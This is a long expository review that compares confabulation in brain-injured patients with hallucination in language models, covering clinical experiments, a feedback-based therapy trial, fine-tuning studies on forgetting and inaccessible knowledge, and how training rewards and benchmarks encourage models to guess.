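Schnider and colleagues tested an older explanation, that patients make things up to fill gaps in memory and avoid embarrassment. If so, patients should make up answers whenever they have a gap, even when nobody could know the answer. The test mixed 15 questions about real people, places and words with 15 about invented ones, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Premont?" Nine of the 15 patients who took it, including two of the five who acted on their confabulations, answered none of the questions about invented ones.

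On average, those five answered 3.2 of the invented questions, compared with 1.1 for the other amnesic patients and 0.8 for healthy volunteers. The differences were not statistically significant, but with so few patients the study could easily have missed a real one. Two of the five confabulators answered more than any healthy volunteer. The result therefore rules out gap-filling as a general explanation of confabulation, though some patients may still do it.

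The 2012 study is more informative because it used both invented questions and Dalla Barba's questionnaire about the patient's life and general knowledge. All 19 patients who took the questionnaire gave at least one false answer. The questionnaire also includes questions to which the right response is "I don't know". In a Spanish version, these include what the patient did on 13 March 1985 and what the non-word "adikapo" means. Nahum and colleagues did not analyse false answers to such questions separately because they were so rare. Of the 25 patients asked about invented people, places and words, 20 answered none of the questions, and the whole group gave 15 answers out of a possible 375.

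Patients who make up what they did yesterday usually admit that they don't know what they did on a random day decades ago. A likely reason is that a question about yesterday brings something to mind, such as going to work, while a question about the date in 1985 or a non-word brings up nothing that feels like a memory. This fits Koriat's view that people judge what they know by what comes to mind when they try to remember. It also suggests that confabulating patients can still abstain when nothing comes to mind, and that they go wrong when they retrieve something false.

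Nahum and colleagues nevertheless count a tendency to fill gaps among the causes of momentary confabulation, because patients who answered more invented questions also gave more false answers to the questionnaire. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because only five patients answered any invented questions. The researchers also treated those answers as momentary confabulations, so the correlation is partly between two measures of the same thing.

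A language model that confidently describes a non-existent concept does what the gap-filling account predicts patients will do, but most of these patients do not do it. A fine-tuned model that did this on every subject would confabulate more indiscriminately than they do.

### Executive failure, retrieval, time and motive

Other researchers have proposed that confabulation results from amnesia together with executive failure, meaning trouble with planning, switching and inhibiting responses. The evidence for this depends on the form of confabulation. In the 1996 study, tests of these abilities did not distinguish patients who acted on their confabulations from those who did not. In the 2012 study, slowness in switching between tasks accounted for 70% of the variation in false answers to the questionnaire. A patient who can't easily drop one line of thought may be slow to reject the first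 thing that comes to mind, which could help explain false answers. It does less to explain why a patient would leave the hospital to go to work.

"Executive failure" is also a broad label, and researchers have proposed theories of strategic retrieval to specify which processes matter. Burgess and Shallice (1996) described how people specify what they are looking for in memory and then edit what they find. Moscovitch and Melo (1997), and later Gilboa and colleagues (2006), argued that confabulation begins with a faulty memory that deficient monitoring fails to catch. In their account, monitoring starts with an immediate "feeling of rightness" about the memory, which may be followed by slower checks against other knowledge. If the feeling is strong but mistaken, the person may never begin the slower checks.

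The best evidence for this view comes from material that isn't tied to a time in the patient's life. Moscovitch and Melo found that confabulating patients gave more erroneous details about historical events as well as personal experiences. Gilboa and colleagues found the same when patients retold fairy tales and Bible stories. Faults in retrieval and monitoring explain these errors more easily than a fault in sensing what applies now, because someone who gives a fairy tale the wrong ending has not confused the past with the present.

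It is less clear that confabulators have a special problem with source monitoring as psychologists usually test it. Nahum and colleagues cite Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor (1997), who found that a confabulating patient did no worse on source-memory tasks than patients who did not confabulate. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, but the study included only one confabulator. Schnider adds that source-memory tasks take deliberate effort, whereas healthy people seem to find the second run of the picture test almost effortless.

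Dalla Barba treats confabulation as a disorder of temporal consciousness, with which people remember their personal past, know their present situation and foresee their own future. Patients may still know who is president or that they went to school, because impersonal knowledge belongs to a separate form of consciousness. In Dalla Barba and La Corte's terms, an object or event has both uniqueness (this pen, which I bought last week) and multiplicity (a pen like any other). Healthy people remember unique events, while confabulators mistake something that happened many times for one particular event.

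Dalla Barba and colleagues found that less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre. Asked how her illness began, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome said that she had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor. The story is implausible only because of her age. Another patient, waiting for his own brain scan, told the radiologist that he had brought in a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that the patient needed a scan too. The radiologist did not suspect that the story was false.

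The anatomical part of the theory is harder to accept. Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that the hippocampus sustains temporal consciousness, so people who have lost it completely on both sides do not confabulate. They cite a review of 79 confabulators, none with hippocampal damage, and 28 further cases. Schnider disagrees, saying that hippocampal damage is often absent in confabulators but "may also be maximal". Cases of maximal damage would refute the anatomical claim if the damage was complete on both sides, but they would not refute the theory's description of patients mistaking habits for events.

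Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues observed that confabulations tend to be more pleasant than the truth, and proposed that the wish for a better situation biases what patients with amnesia recall. Schnider's group tested a consequence of this idea in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Liverani, Manuel and colleagues, 2016). They gave 19 healthy people the two-run test with pleasant and neutral pictures while recording electrical activity from the scalp. The signal associated with reality filtering was equally strong for both kinds of picture.

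That counts against the idea that pleasant memories get past the filter more easily, at least in healthy people, who made few errors in any condition. It is weak evidence about whether wishes affect which memories come to patients' minds in the first place. Confabulations are not always comforting. One patient in the 2012 study believed that his wife and daughter had just died and that he had to arrange their funeral, though both regularly visited him.

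### Treating confabulation with feedback

If patients confabulate because they fail to check their memories, showing them their errors may help. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, tried this in Granada with 20 patients who had been confabulating for at least three months without improvement. Ten received treatment immediately and the other ten waited three weeks. Half of all the patients had suffered strokes on the right side of the brain, and most of the others had head injuries or aneurysms. The researchers excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so the results may not apply to Korsakoff's syndrome.

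The treatment ran for nine sessions over three weeks. In each session, patients studied 12 items, such as words, celebrities' faces, news stories or photographs from their own lives. They recalled the items immediately and again after ten minutes, and said whether they had seen, heard or imagined each one and who had presented it. The therapist then went through every error and showed the original items again, so patients had no reason to doubt the correction. She also told patients to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess.

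The researchers measured the effect in three sessions without feedback, before and after the three weeks, using material that never appeared in the treatment. The table gives the average number of responses of each kind.

| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct responses | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
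| No response | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Errors about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

Among treated patients, correct responses rose from 42% to 84% of all correct and confabulated responses combined. In the waiting group, they fell from 41% to 38%. Five patients from the waiting group later received the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.

Greater caution does not explain this, because patients gave almost twice as many right answers and left slightly fewer questions unanswered. If they had only raised their answer threshold, they would have given fewer right answers and left more questions unanswered. They had become better at telling true memories from false ones, or had learned the items better because the therapist also told them to pay more attention to what they studied. The study's design cannot separate these two effects.

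The 15 patients who completed treatment took standard memory tests before and after it, and the results suggest that their monitoring improved. Correct free recall of a word list hardly changed (from 1.9 to 2.1 words after a long delay), but false words in free recall fell from 11.8 to 5.4. When patients had to recognise the words among others, false alarms fell from 12.5 to 7.4, while hits stayed about the same (12.6 and 13.2). A stricter threshold would have reduced both hits and false alarms. This comparison had no untreated group, so some of the change could have come from taking the tests twice.

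The gains extended beyond the laboratory material. False answers to Dalla Barba's questions fell from 17.4 to 7.4. All 15 patients had been acting on their confabulations, and only two still did after treatment, according to relatives and therapists. The evidence that the effect lasted is much weaker, because only five patients returned for follow-up. Three of them averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, more than the treated group had made just after treatment.

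The trial also had weaknesses that could exaggerate the effect. Triviño and colleagues assigned patients by order of arrival and later by where they lived, rather than at random, and registered the trial only after seeing the results. The therapist knew who was receiving treatment, and the waiting group had no comparable sessions with her. Even so, these weaknesses can't easily account for all of such a large difference on untrained material, and the waiting group shows that the patients were not simply recovering without treatment.

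The waiting patients got worse. They left fewer questions unanswered and confabulated more, with almost no gain in correct responses. Triviño and colleagues suggest that confabulating without correction encourages more confabulation. Another possible explanation is that the second test used the same material as the first, so items and false answers from three weeks earlier had become familiar.

Because three weeks is a short time to restore a process destroyed by injury, Triviño and colleagues suggest that the patients could still check their memories but rarely did so, since no other memory competed with the first one that came to mind and they had no doubts about it. On this interpretation, feedback taught them when to check. This is consistent with the little certainty they expressed in the few confabulations that remained after treatment. The trial is encouraging evidence that people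 can learn to monitor their memories better and apply that skill to new material, but it does not show whether feedback repaired the early signal or taught patients to manage without it.

### How far memory and monitoring separate

The clinical studies show more clearly that people can have amnesia without confabulating than that they can confabulate without amnesia. Some people with severe amnesia rarely confabulate, and a treated patient can confabulate much less while recalling few more words from a list. Patients who confabulate have been shown to keep only part of their memory. Some who act on false memories recognise pictures as well as healthy people do, so they have stored the information, but they can hardly recall any of it unaided. Both Swiss studies included only patients with amnesia, so neither could show whether a monitoring fault produces confabulation in someone whose memory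 is otherwise good.

Most confabulators have both poor recall and poor monitoring, in proportions that differ between forms of confabulation. The reality filter explains why some patients act on outdated beliefs, but not why the woman with the head injury put 37 false words into a list. Deficient retrieval and checking can explain mistakes about fairy tales, and slow switching predicts false answers to questions. No single mechanism explains all of these errors, so a patient's false statement is poor evidence of what the injury has damaged unless one also knows what the patient can recognise, which questions they leave unanswered and whether they act on what they say.

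## The view that fine-tuning damages stored knowledge

Damaged memory is an obvious possible cause of false answers, although severe amnesia does not always make people confabulate. The corresponding idea for language models is that learning new facts during fine-tuning damages old ones. There is good evidence that this happens, but it is less clear how much of their confabulation it can explain.

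### Errors that come with new facts

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They sorted facts into four categories by how reliably PaLM 2 gave the right answer before fine-tuning. A fact was highly known if the model's top answer was right under every set of worked examples, and maybe known if it was right under only some sets, as with the capital of Toledo District. A fact was weakly known if the right answer appeared only among randomly sampled answers, and unknown if it never appeared.

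They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The larger the share of unknown facts, the lower the accuracy. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and had learned few of them when it performed best. Up to that point, training without them gave nearly the same accuracy. But after 50 passes through the data, the model had learned them all, and its accuracy was clearly worse than if it had never seen them.

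A linear formula describes the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. Learning unknown examples that make up a tenth of the training set therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, roughly as much as learning the same number of known examples raises it.

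The largest losses came when the training set contained only unknown facts. Accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. A habit of answering when knowledge is missing would not obviously cause this drop, because the model knew these facts when training began.

Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless thought the model had learned to give answers with no basis in its stored knowledge, because errors also spread to kinds of question absent from the training set. New facts had a smaller effect on those questions (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3), as one might expect if new facts mainly damage similar old ones. But the benefit of known facts shrank by a similar proportion, so perhaps everything the model learned transferred less well to other kinds of question.

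In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) argued that fine-tuning damages stored knowledge. They trained a small transformer language model on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. When they fine-tuned it on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced how much the model eventually forgot but did not prevent the initial drop in recall.

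A transformer has attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and store much of the model's factual knowledge. Attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a tiny network with no attention layers behaved in much the same way. Zucchet and colleagues concluded that new facts had corrupted the associations stored in the feed-forward layers. They also found that the model made confident wrong predictions about people it had never encountered. This began in pretraining, as soon as the model learned facts about individuals, so at least this form of invention does not require damage from fine-tuning.

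### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, returned to the 2024 design and interpreted the errors as forgetting. They trained the model on 8,000 highly known facts, to teach it the question format, and on 8,000 unknown facts, which it had to learn. They kept a third set, also of highly known facts, out of training to measure what the model forgot.

In the main experiments, with the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the data. It then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. Accuracy did not decline this way when the training set contained only known facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 pairings of biological terms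 with database identifiers that a model already got right. The pairings left out of the training set were likewise more vulnerable, degrading ten times as fast as those included in it.

Kaplan and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the loss. One was to train only some of the model's parameters and freeze the rest. The other was self-distillation. After one pass through the known facts, they froze a copy of the model, and from then on they penalised the model for giving different probabilities from the copy:

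loss = prediction loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

| What they trained | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Whole model, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Whole model, known facts only | None in training | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This may suit a developer who wants to teach a format or a style. But in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one part of it.

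With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts as before, but its held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from its peak, so learning new facts need not destroy old ones. Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well, leaving held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%.

Both remedies also helped when Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on held-out facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the largest drop amounts to about 17 answers.

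### Bergadena and Milan

To find out why new facts damage old ones, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If the damage occurred because the model ran out of storage capacity, a million new facts of either kind should have displaced old ones.

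The model learned all the new facts, whether the places had name-like labels or random identifiers. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every scale. The loss depended mainly on the place's name, and changing whether places belonged to real countries, invented ones or random codes made little difference.

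The researchers then replaced one or two pieces of each name with fragments of identifiers and trained on 10,000 places of each kind. They measured how similar the invented places were to real cities by taking the cosine between the model's internal representations of them before fine-tuning (a cosine of 1 means the representations point in the same direction).

| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
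|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name made from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of memory. Each place x has a key k(x), the vector that represents it inside the network, and each country y has an answer direction u(y). The memory is a matrix W that adds up one product for every stored fact, so Milan contributes u(Italy)k(Milan)ᵀ. To answer a question about Milan, the network gives each country a score and picks the highest:

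s(y, Milan) = u(y)ᵀ W k(Milan)

If all keys had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, W k(Milan) would be exactly u(Italy), with no interference from other facts. But similar places have similar keys, so facts about one place affect the scores for another.

Now suppose that fine-tuning teaches the model that Bergadena is in Greece. Training reduces −log p(Greece | Bergadena). The slope of this loss with respect to a country's score is p(y) for every country except Greece, for which it is p(Greece) − 1. One step with learning rate η therefore changes the memory by

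ΔW = η [u(Greece) − ū] k(Bergadena)ᵀ

where ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. Multiplying ΔW by Milan's key shows what the step does to Milan:

change in s(y, Milan) = η × u(y)·[u(Greece) − ū] × ρ

where ρ = k(Bergadena)·k(Milan) is the overlap between the two keys. For example, suppose the answer directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and the model initially gives Bergadena a 10% chance of being in Greece and a 30% chance of being in Italy. Greece's score for Milan then rises by 0.9ηρ and Italy's falls by 0.3ηρ, so Italy's lead shrinks by 1.2ηρ. With no overlap, nothing happens to Milan.

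One such step is rarely enough to change an answer, but a million new facts push Milan's scores many times. Many of these pushes point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so it is their squares that add up. If there are M new facts, the relevant total is S = Σρ², or M times the average squared overlap. Treating the answer directions as random vectors in d dimensions, Kaplan and colleagues find that the typical disturbance is proportional to η√(S/d). The model forgets Milan if the disturbance exceeds m, Italy's original lead over the next country:

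Pr(forget Milan) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

where g is a decreasing function. Quadrupling the number of new facts doubles the typical disturbance, and so does doubling their overlap with Milan. Facts with a small lead should be the most vulnerable. This fits the finding that accuracy fell by about 21 points on maybe-known facts but by 13 on highly known ones, measured from before fine-tuning. The formula also suggests why self-distillation works better than penalties on parameter changes. The damage reaches Milan through the scores of competing answers, which self-distillation holds in place, whereas a general limit on parameter changes takes no account of which old facts are close to the new ones.

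The derivation assumes that keys stay fixed and that every new fact has a different answer, though countries repeat in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and even that prediction is wrong if the similarities are used as measured. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places give at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with about 10 for the names. One possible reason is that the raw similarity includes features common to all the keys, which change every country's score by about the same amount and so have little effect on which country scores highest.

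### Errors that the experiments leave out

Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to answer the question correctly. This is a reasonable way to measure forgetting, but it leaves out made-up answers to unfamiliar questions, such as GPT-4o's false answers about events after its knowledge cutoff.

Kaplan and colleagues argue against a behavioural account, in which fine-tuning teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows. They reason that if the errors came from a habit of answering, training on a million random identifiers would cause about as many errors as training on a million name-like places, since both involve the same number of unknown facts, but the two do not cause similar numbers of errors.

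This is a good reason to think that a general habit of answering did not cause the loss of known facts, but such a habit may still have formed. A model trained on identifiers could retain nearly all its known facts and still name a country for every unfamiliar town, and a test of only known facts would show almost no hallucination. Habits may also spread more easily between similar questions, so one learned from random identifiers might not affect questions about real places.

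Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 experiments give some idea of how much this omission matters. In one, half the training examples were facts the model didn't know, and the researchers replaced the answers to these with "I don't know". The table shows how the two versions of the model responded per 100 test questions, many of which were about facts the model had never known.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
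|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the answers, best stopping point | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Trained on the answers, end of training | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| Trained to abstain, best stopping point | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| Trained to abstain, end of training | 34 | 21 | 44 |

Continuing to train on the unknown answers added about four wrong answers per hundred. Training the model to abstain removed about 40, but also removed some right ones. Most of the false answers in this test therefore came from the model answering when it lacked the answer or couldn't produce it, rather than from damage to known facts late in training.

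The damage account explains how Greece can replace Italy as the answer for Milan, but not why a model that only slightly favors any country would name one instead of abstaining. In the associative-memory formula, the model always names the country with the highest score.

### Lost or out of reach

A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still store the old fact. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the errors they measured may be failures of recall, and one of their results points to this explanation. Training only on highly known facts lowered accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to 4–5%, though there were no new facts to overwrite them. They suggest that training on easy facts makes the model worse at the harder retrieval that weakly known facts need.

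Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, proposed that performance often drops because training disrupts how a model applies its knowledge to a task, while the knowledge itself stays intact. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found strong evidence of this in one case. They pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, where each group's hometowns, employers and other details came from its own list, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details came from the second group's list. During fine-tuning, recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the first group again, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

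Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. Because the new answers come from one list, training pushes the representations of every person towards that list, which hides answers from the other one. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, and further training reverses it. Each old fact also drifts in its own direction, and this damage accumulates. If the new answers come from both lists, the shared shift mostly cancels out, leaving only the gradual damage. Kaplan and colleagues' invented places are closer to this case, since their countries are also the answers to old questions. Their experiments may therefore involve more real damage than those with new answers of only one kind.

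The same thing happened in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Fine-tuning on invented people with random employers, cities and languages made it fail on facts it had known, and continued training brought many of them back. When the model was fine-tuned on real products and their manufacturers, the old facts did not return by themselves. Palit and colleagues then removed a single direction from the change that training had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced accuracy on the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were equally accurate on those, the edited model recalled more old facts.

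Fine-tuning can also suppress knowledge much faster than it erases it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but lost the ability to interpret them in a given text only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning rate should double the time until a rule disappears from the output but quadruple the time until the model can no longer interpret it. These were rules of grammar rather than facts, though a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap.

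Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied how common inaccessible knowledge is in ordinary models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models ten questions about each. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appears, and asked it to continue the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were right. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, for example two about where the band Oasis played its first gig and two about which band first played at that club. To pass, a model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

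The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. But without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before answering), they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Even with thinking, they failed on 11–12%. In models built to reason this way, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

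The gap between encoding and recall depends partly on the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as recalled only after four out of four. GPT-5 answered 83% of the direct questions about encoded facts but only 74% of the reversed ones, and a failure on either kind counts against recall. But recall still differs between popular and obscure facts, which are held to the same standard. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited. It directly recalled 85% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63% of those from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues did not fine-tune any model, so their results don't show how much of the forgetting in other studies is loss of access. But inaccessible knowledge is evidently common enough that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a fact is missing.

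### Confabulation and semantic illusion

Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish semantic illusions, which some rewording of the question corrects, from confabulations, which persist however the question is worded. To tell the two apart, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, as well as different instructions and sampling settings.

The distinction has some practical value. Seven methods for correcting hallucinations, given only the original question, fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. But the distinction does not separate lost knowledge from inaccessible knowledge. If a model can produce a fact only when given the surrounding article or allowed to reason first, it may fail on every paraphrase of the question, and the failure would count as a confabulation. Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation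 rate as an upper limit on the knowledge a model cannot access, because an untried paraphrase might succeed.

The test can also mistake lucky guesses for stored knowledge. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts. This is a concern because only 13–17% of the paraphrases produced a correct answer for the typical semantic illusion. However, the labels changed little after about ten paraphrases, whereas pure guessing would have continued to produce new successes.

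The most important result for the damage account comes from changing the instructions. When these asked only for an answer, 36% of errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When one of the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed. A question was reclassified if the model said "I don't know" even once under any of the conditions, so the models did not necessarily abstain reliably. But for most questions where no rewording brought out the right answer, they could at least sometimes indicate that they lacked it.

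## The view that fine-tuning teaches a default answer when knowledge is missing

If an added instruction can get a model to say "I don't know", its usual tendency to answer without the relevant knowledge may be a learned default rather than a result of damaged memory. Fine-tuning could teach this default by training the model to give answers it has no way of knowing, even if the model loses no existing knowledge.

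### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for this view in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that turns the graph into answers. If the fine-tuning data pairs the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", and the model already has this fact, it learns to answer from facts it has. If the data also includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the answer, "Solo", wasn't in the pretraining data, the same training pushes the model to produce a title for which it has no basis. The answer is correct, but the person who wrote it can't see which facts the model has.

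Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more for the same reason. An earlier post, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, traced the problem to human demonstrators who may know more than the model imitating them.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument as a dilemma. If the model only memorises the answer about Han Solo, the training is harmless but not very useful, since developers want the model to answer new questions. If it generalises from the example, it learns to make things up. Conversely, a model that imitates another model's abstentions may learn to withhold answers it knows.

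Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters also updates its stored facts, so the model would learn that the film is called "Solo". It can learn such facts, but Gekhman and colleagues found that it does so slowly, so it still lacks them for much of the training. The second was that supervised fine-tuning made models hallucinate less in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. However, that paper measured made-up information in tasks such as summarising a given text, whereas Goldberg's argument is about questions that a model must answer from memory.

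### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues turned the argument into a hypothesis they could test. On familiar examples, the pretrained model already associates the question with the answer, which makes the example easy to fit. On unfamiliar ones it has no such association, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with them. The best it can do in this way is what Kang and colleagues call an intelligent "blind guess":

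P_unf = arg min_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here P is a probability distribution over responses, L is the loss, and sᵢ is the target response in supervised fine-tuning or the reward function in reinforcement learning. The guess is blind because P is the same for every question. Kang and colleagues propose that a model learns P_unf during fine-tuning and increasingly falls back on it as questions become less familiar.

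In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on one example is −log P(sᵢ), where sᵢ is the target response. If n_y of the n unfamiliar examples have the target y, their total loss is −Σ n_y log P(y), which is smallest when P(y) = n_y/n. The best blind guess therefore gives each response a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. If half of them have the answer B and half have C, assigning 50% to each of those letters gives a loss of 0.69 per example, while assigning 25% to each of A, B, C and D gives 1.39.

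Taken literally, the formula ignores even the wording of the question. A real model presumably uses the wording, and so will name a person when asked who wrote a book. Still, the loss favours abstention only if some of the unfamiliar examples include it.

### Moving the "I don't know" labels

Kang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B, first with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They fine-tuned one model on each of two training sets. In both sets, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. The answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but were half B and half C in the second. Both models tended to predict the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

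Their experiment with questions from the TriviaQA dataset is closer to the confabulation problem. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 samples, and trained three models that differed only in which training questions had "I don't know" in place of the right answer. To see what the hypothesis predicts, suppose 40 of every 100 training questions are unfamiliar.

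| Training answers | Predicted abstention, familiar questions | Predicted abstention, unfamiliar questions | What happened as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0% | 0% | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for the 40 unfamiliar questions | 0% | 100% | More abstentions |
| "I don't know" for 40 questions chosen at random | 40% | 40% | No change in behaviour |

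Training with random labels included just as many "I don't know" answers, but the model's abstentions no longer tracked its knowledge. So training has to pair the phrase with unfamiliar questions, not just teach the model to use it often.

The result also shows that Llama 2 had some internal information about familiarity, because otherwise it could not have learned to abstain selectively on new questions. The model trained with random labels started from the same pretrained model, so it probably had this information too, but its training did not teach it to use that information when abstaining. An evaluator who calculated d′ from its answers and abstentions would get roughly zero and might wrongly conclude that it lacked the information.

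Two details limit these results. Kang and colleagues counted a trivia question as "unfamiliar" even if the model answered it correctly in 5 of 12 samples, so training on "I don't know" also taught the model to withhold some answers it could partly recall. They also used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. A model that can change all its parameters may memorise more of the unfamiliar answers and rely less on blind guessing.

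### When guessing pays

Goldberg and Schulman both saw reinforcement learning as part of the remedy, because made-up answers will usually be wrong and so score badly. Whether it discourages guessing depends on the scores. Kang and colleagues gave models a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the probability of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

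In one version, abstaining also earned −3, so answering is better whenever p, the probability of being correct, is above zero. In the other version, abstaining earned 0, so answering is better only when p exceeds 0.6. A random choice among four letters has p = 0.25 and an expected reward of −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The models behaved accordingly on both MMLU and TriviaQA. As questions became less familiar, they guessed more often if abstaining earned −3 and abstained more often if it earned 0.

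The threshold of 0.6 follows from the formula that Koriat and Goldsmith applied to people. The two reward schemes changed the incentive to abstain but not the facts available to the model, so this is a clear case of training that moves the answer threshold.

Reinforcement learning can only reward abstentions that the model already sometimes produces, so Goldberg suggested starting with some supervised training in abstention. Kang and colleagues did this, starting reinforcement learning with models that abstained on about half of the MMLU questions and 40% of the trivia questions.

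For long answers, developers often get the scores from a reward model trained to rate responses, and reward models can acquire defaults too. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model increasingly rated unfamiliar answers as correct, and when they were all incorrect, it increasingly rated them as incorrect. A reward model trained on another model's true statements can therefore learn to give high scores to claims it can't verify, and a model trained on those scores can learn to make more such claims.

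To avoid this, Kang and colleagues trained a "conservative" reward model on Llama 2's own responses, which are mostly false when it lacks the relevant knowledge. They compared it with a reward model trained on responses from GPT-3.5.

| Training | True share of facts in biographies | True share of facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
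| Reinforcement with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the supervised model produced a false answer about a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. After training with the conservative reward model, it gave a vaguer but nearly correct answer, describing a series of short films featuring puppets.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

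In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Because a wrong answer loses no points, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and a model gets its best expected score by always guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

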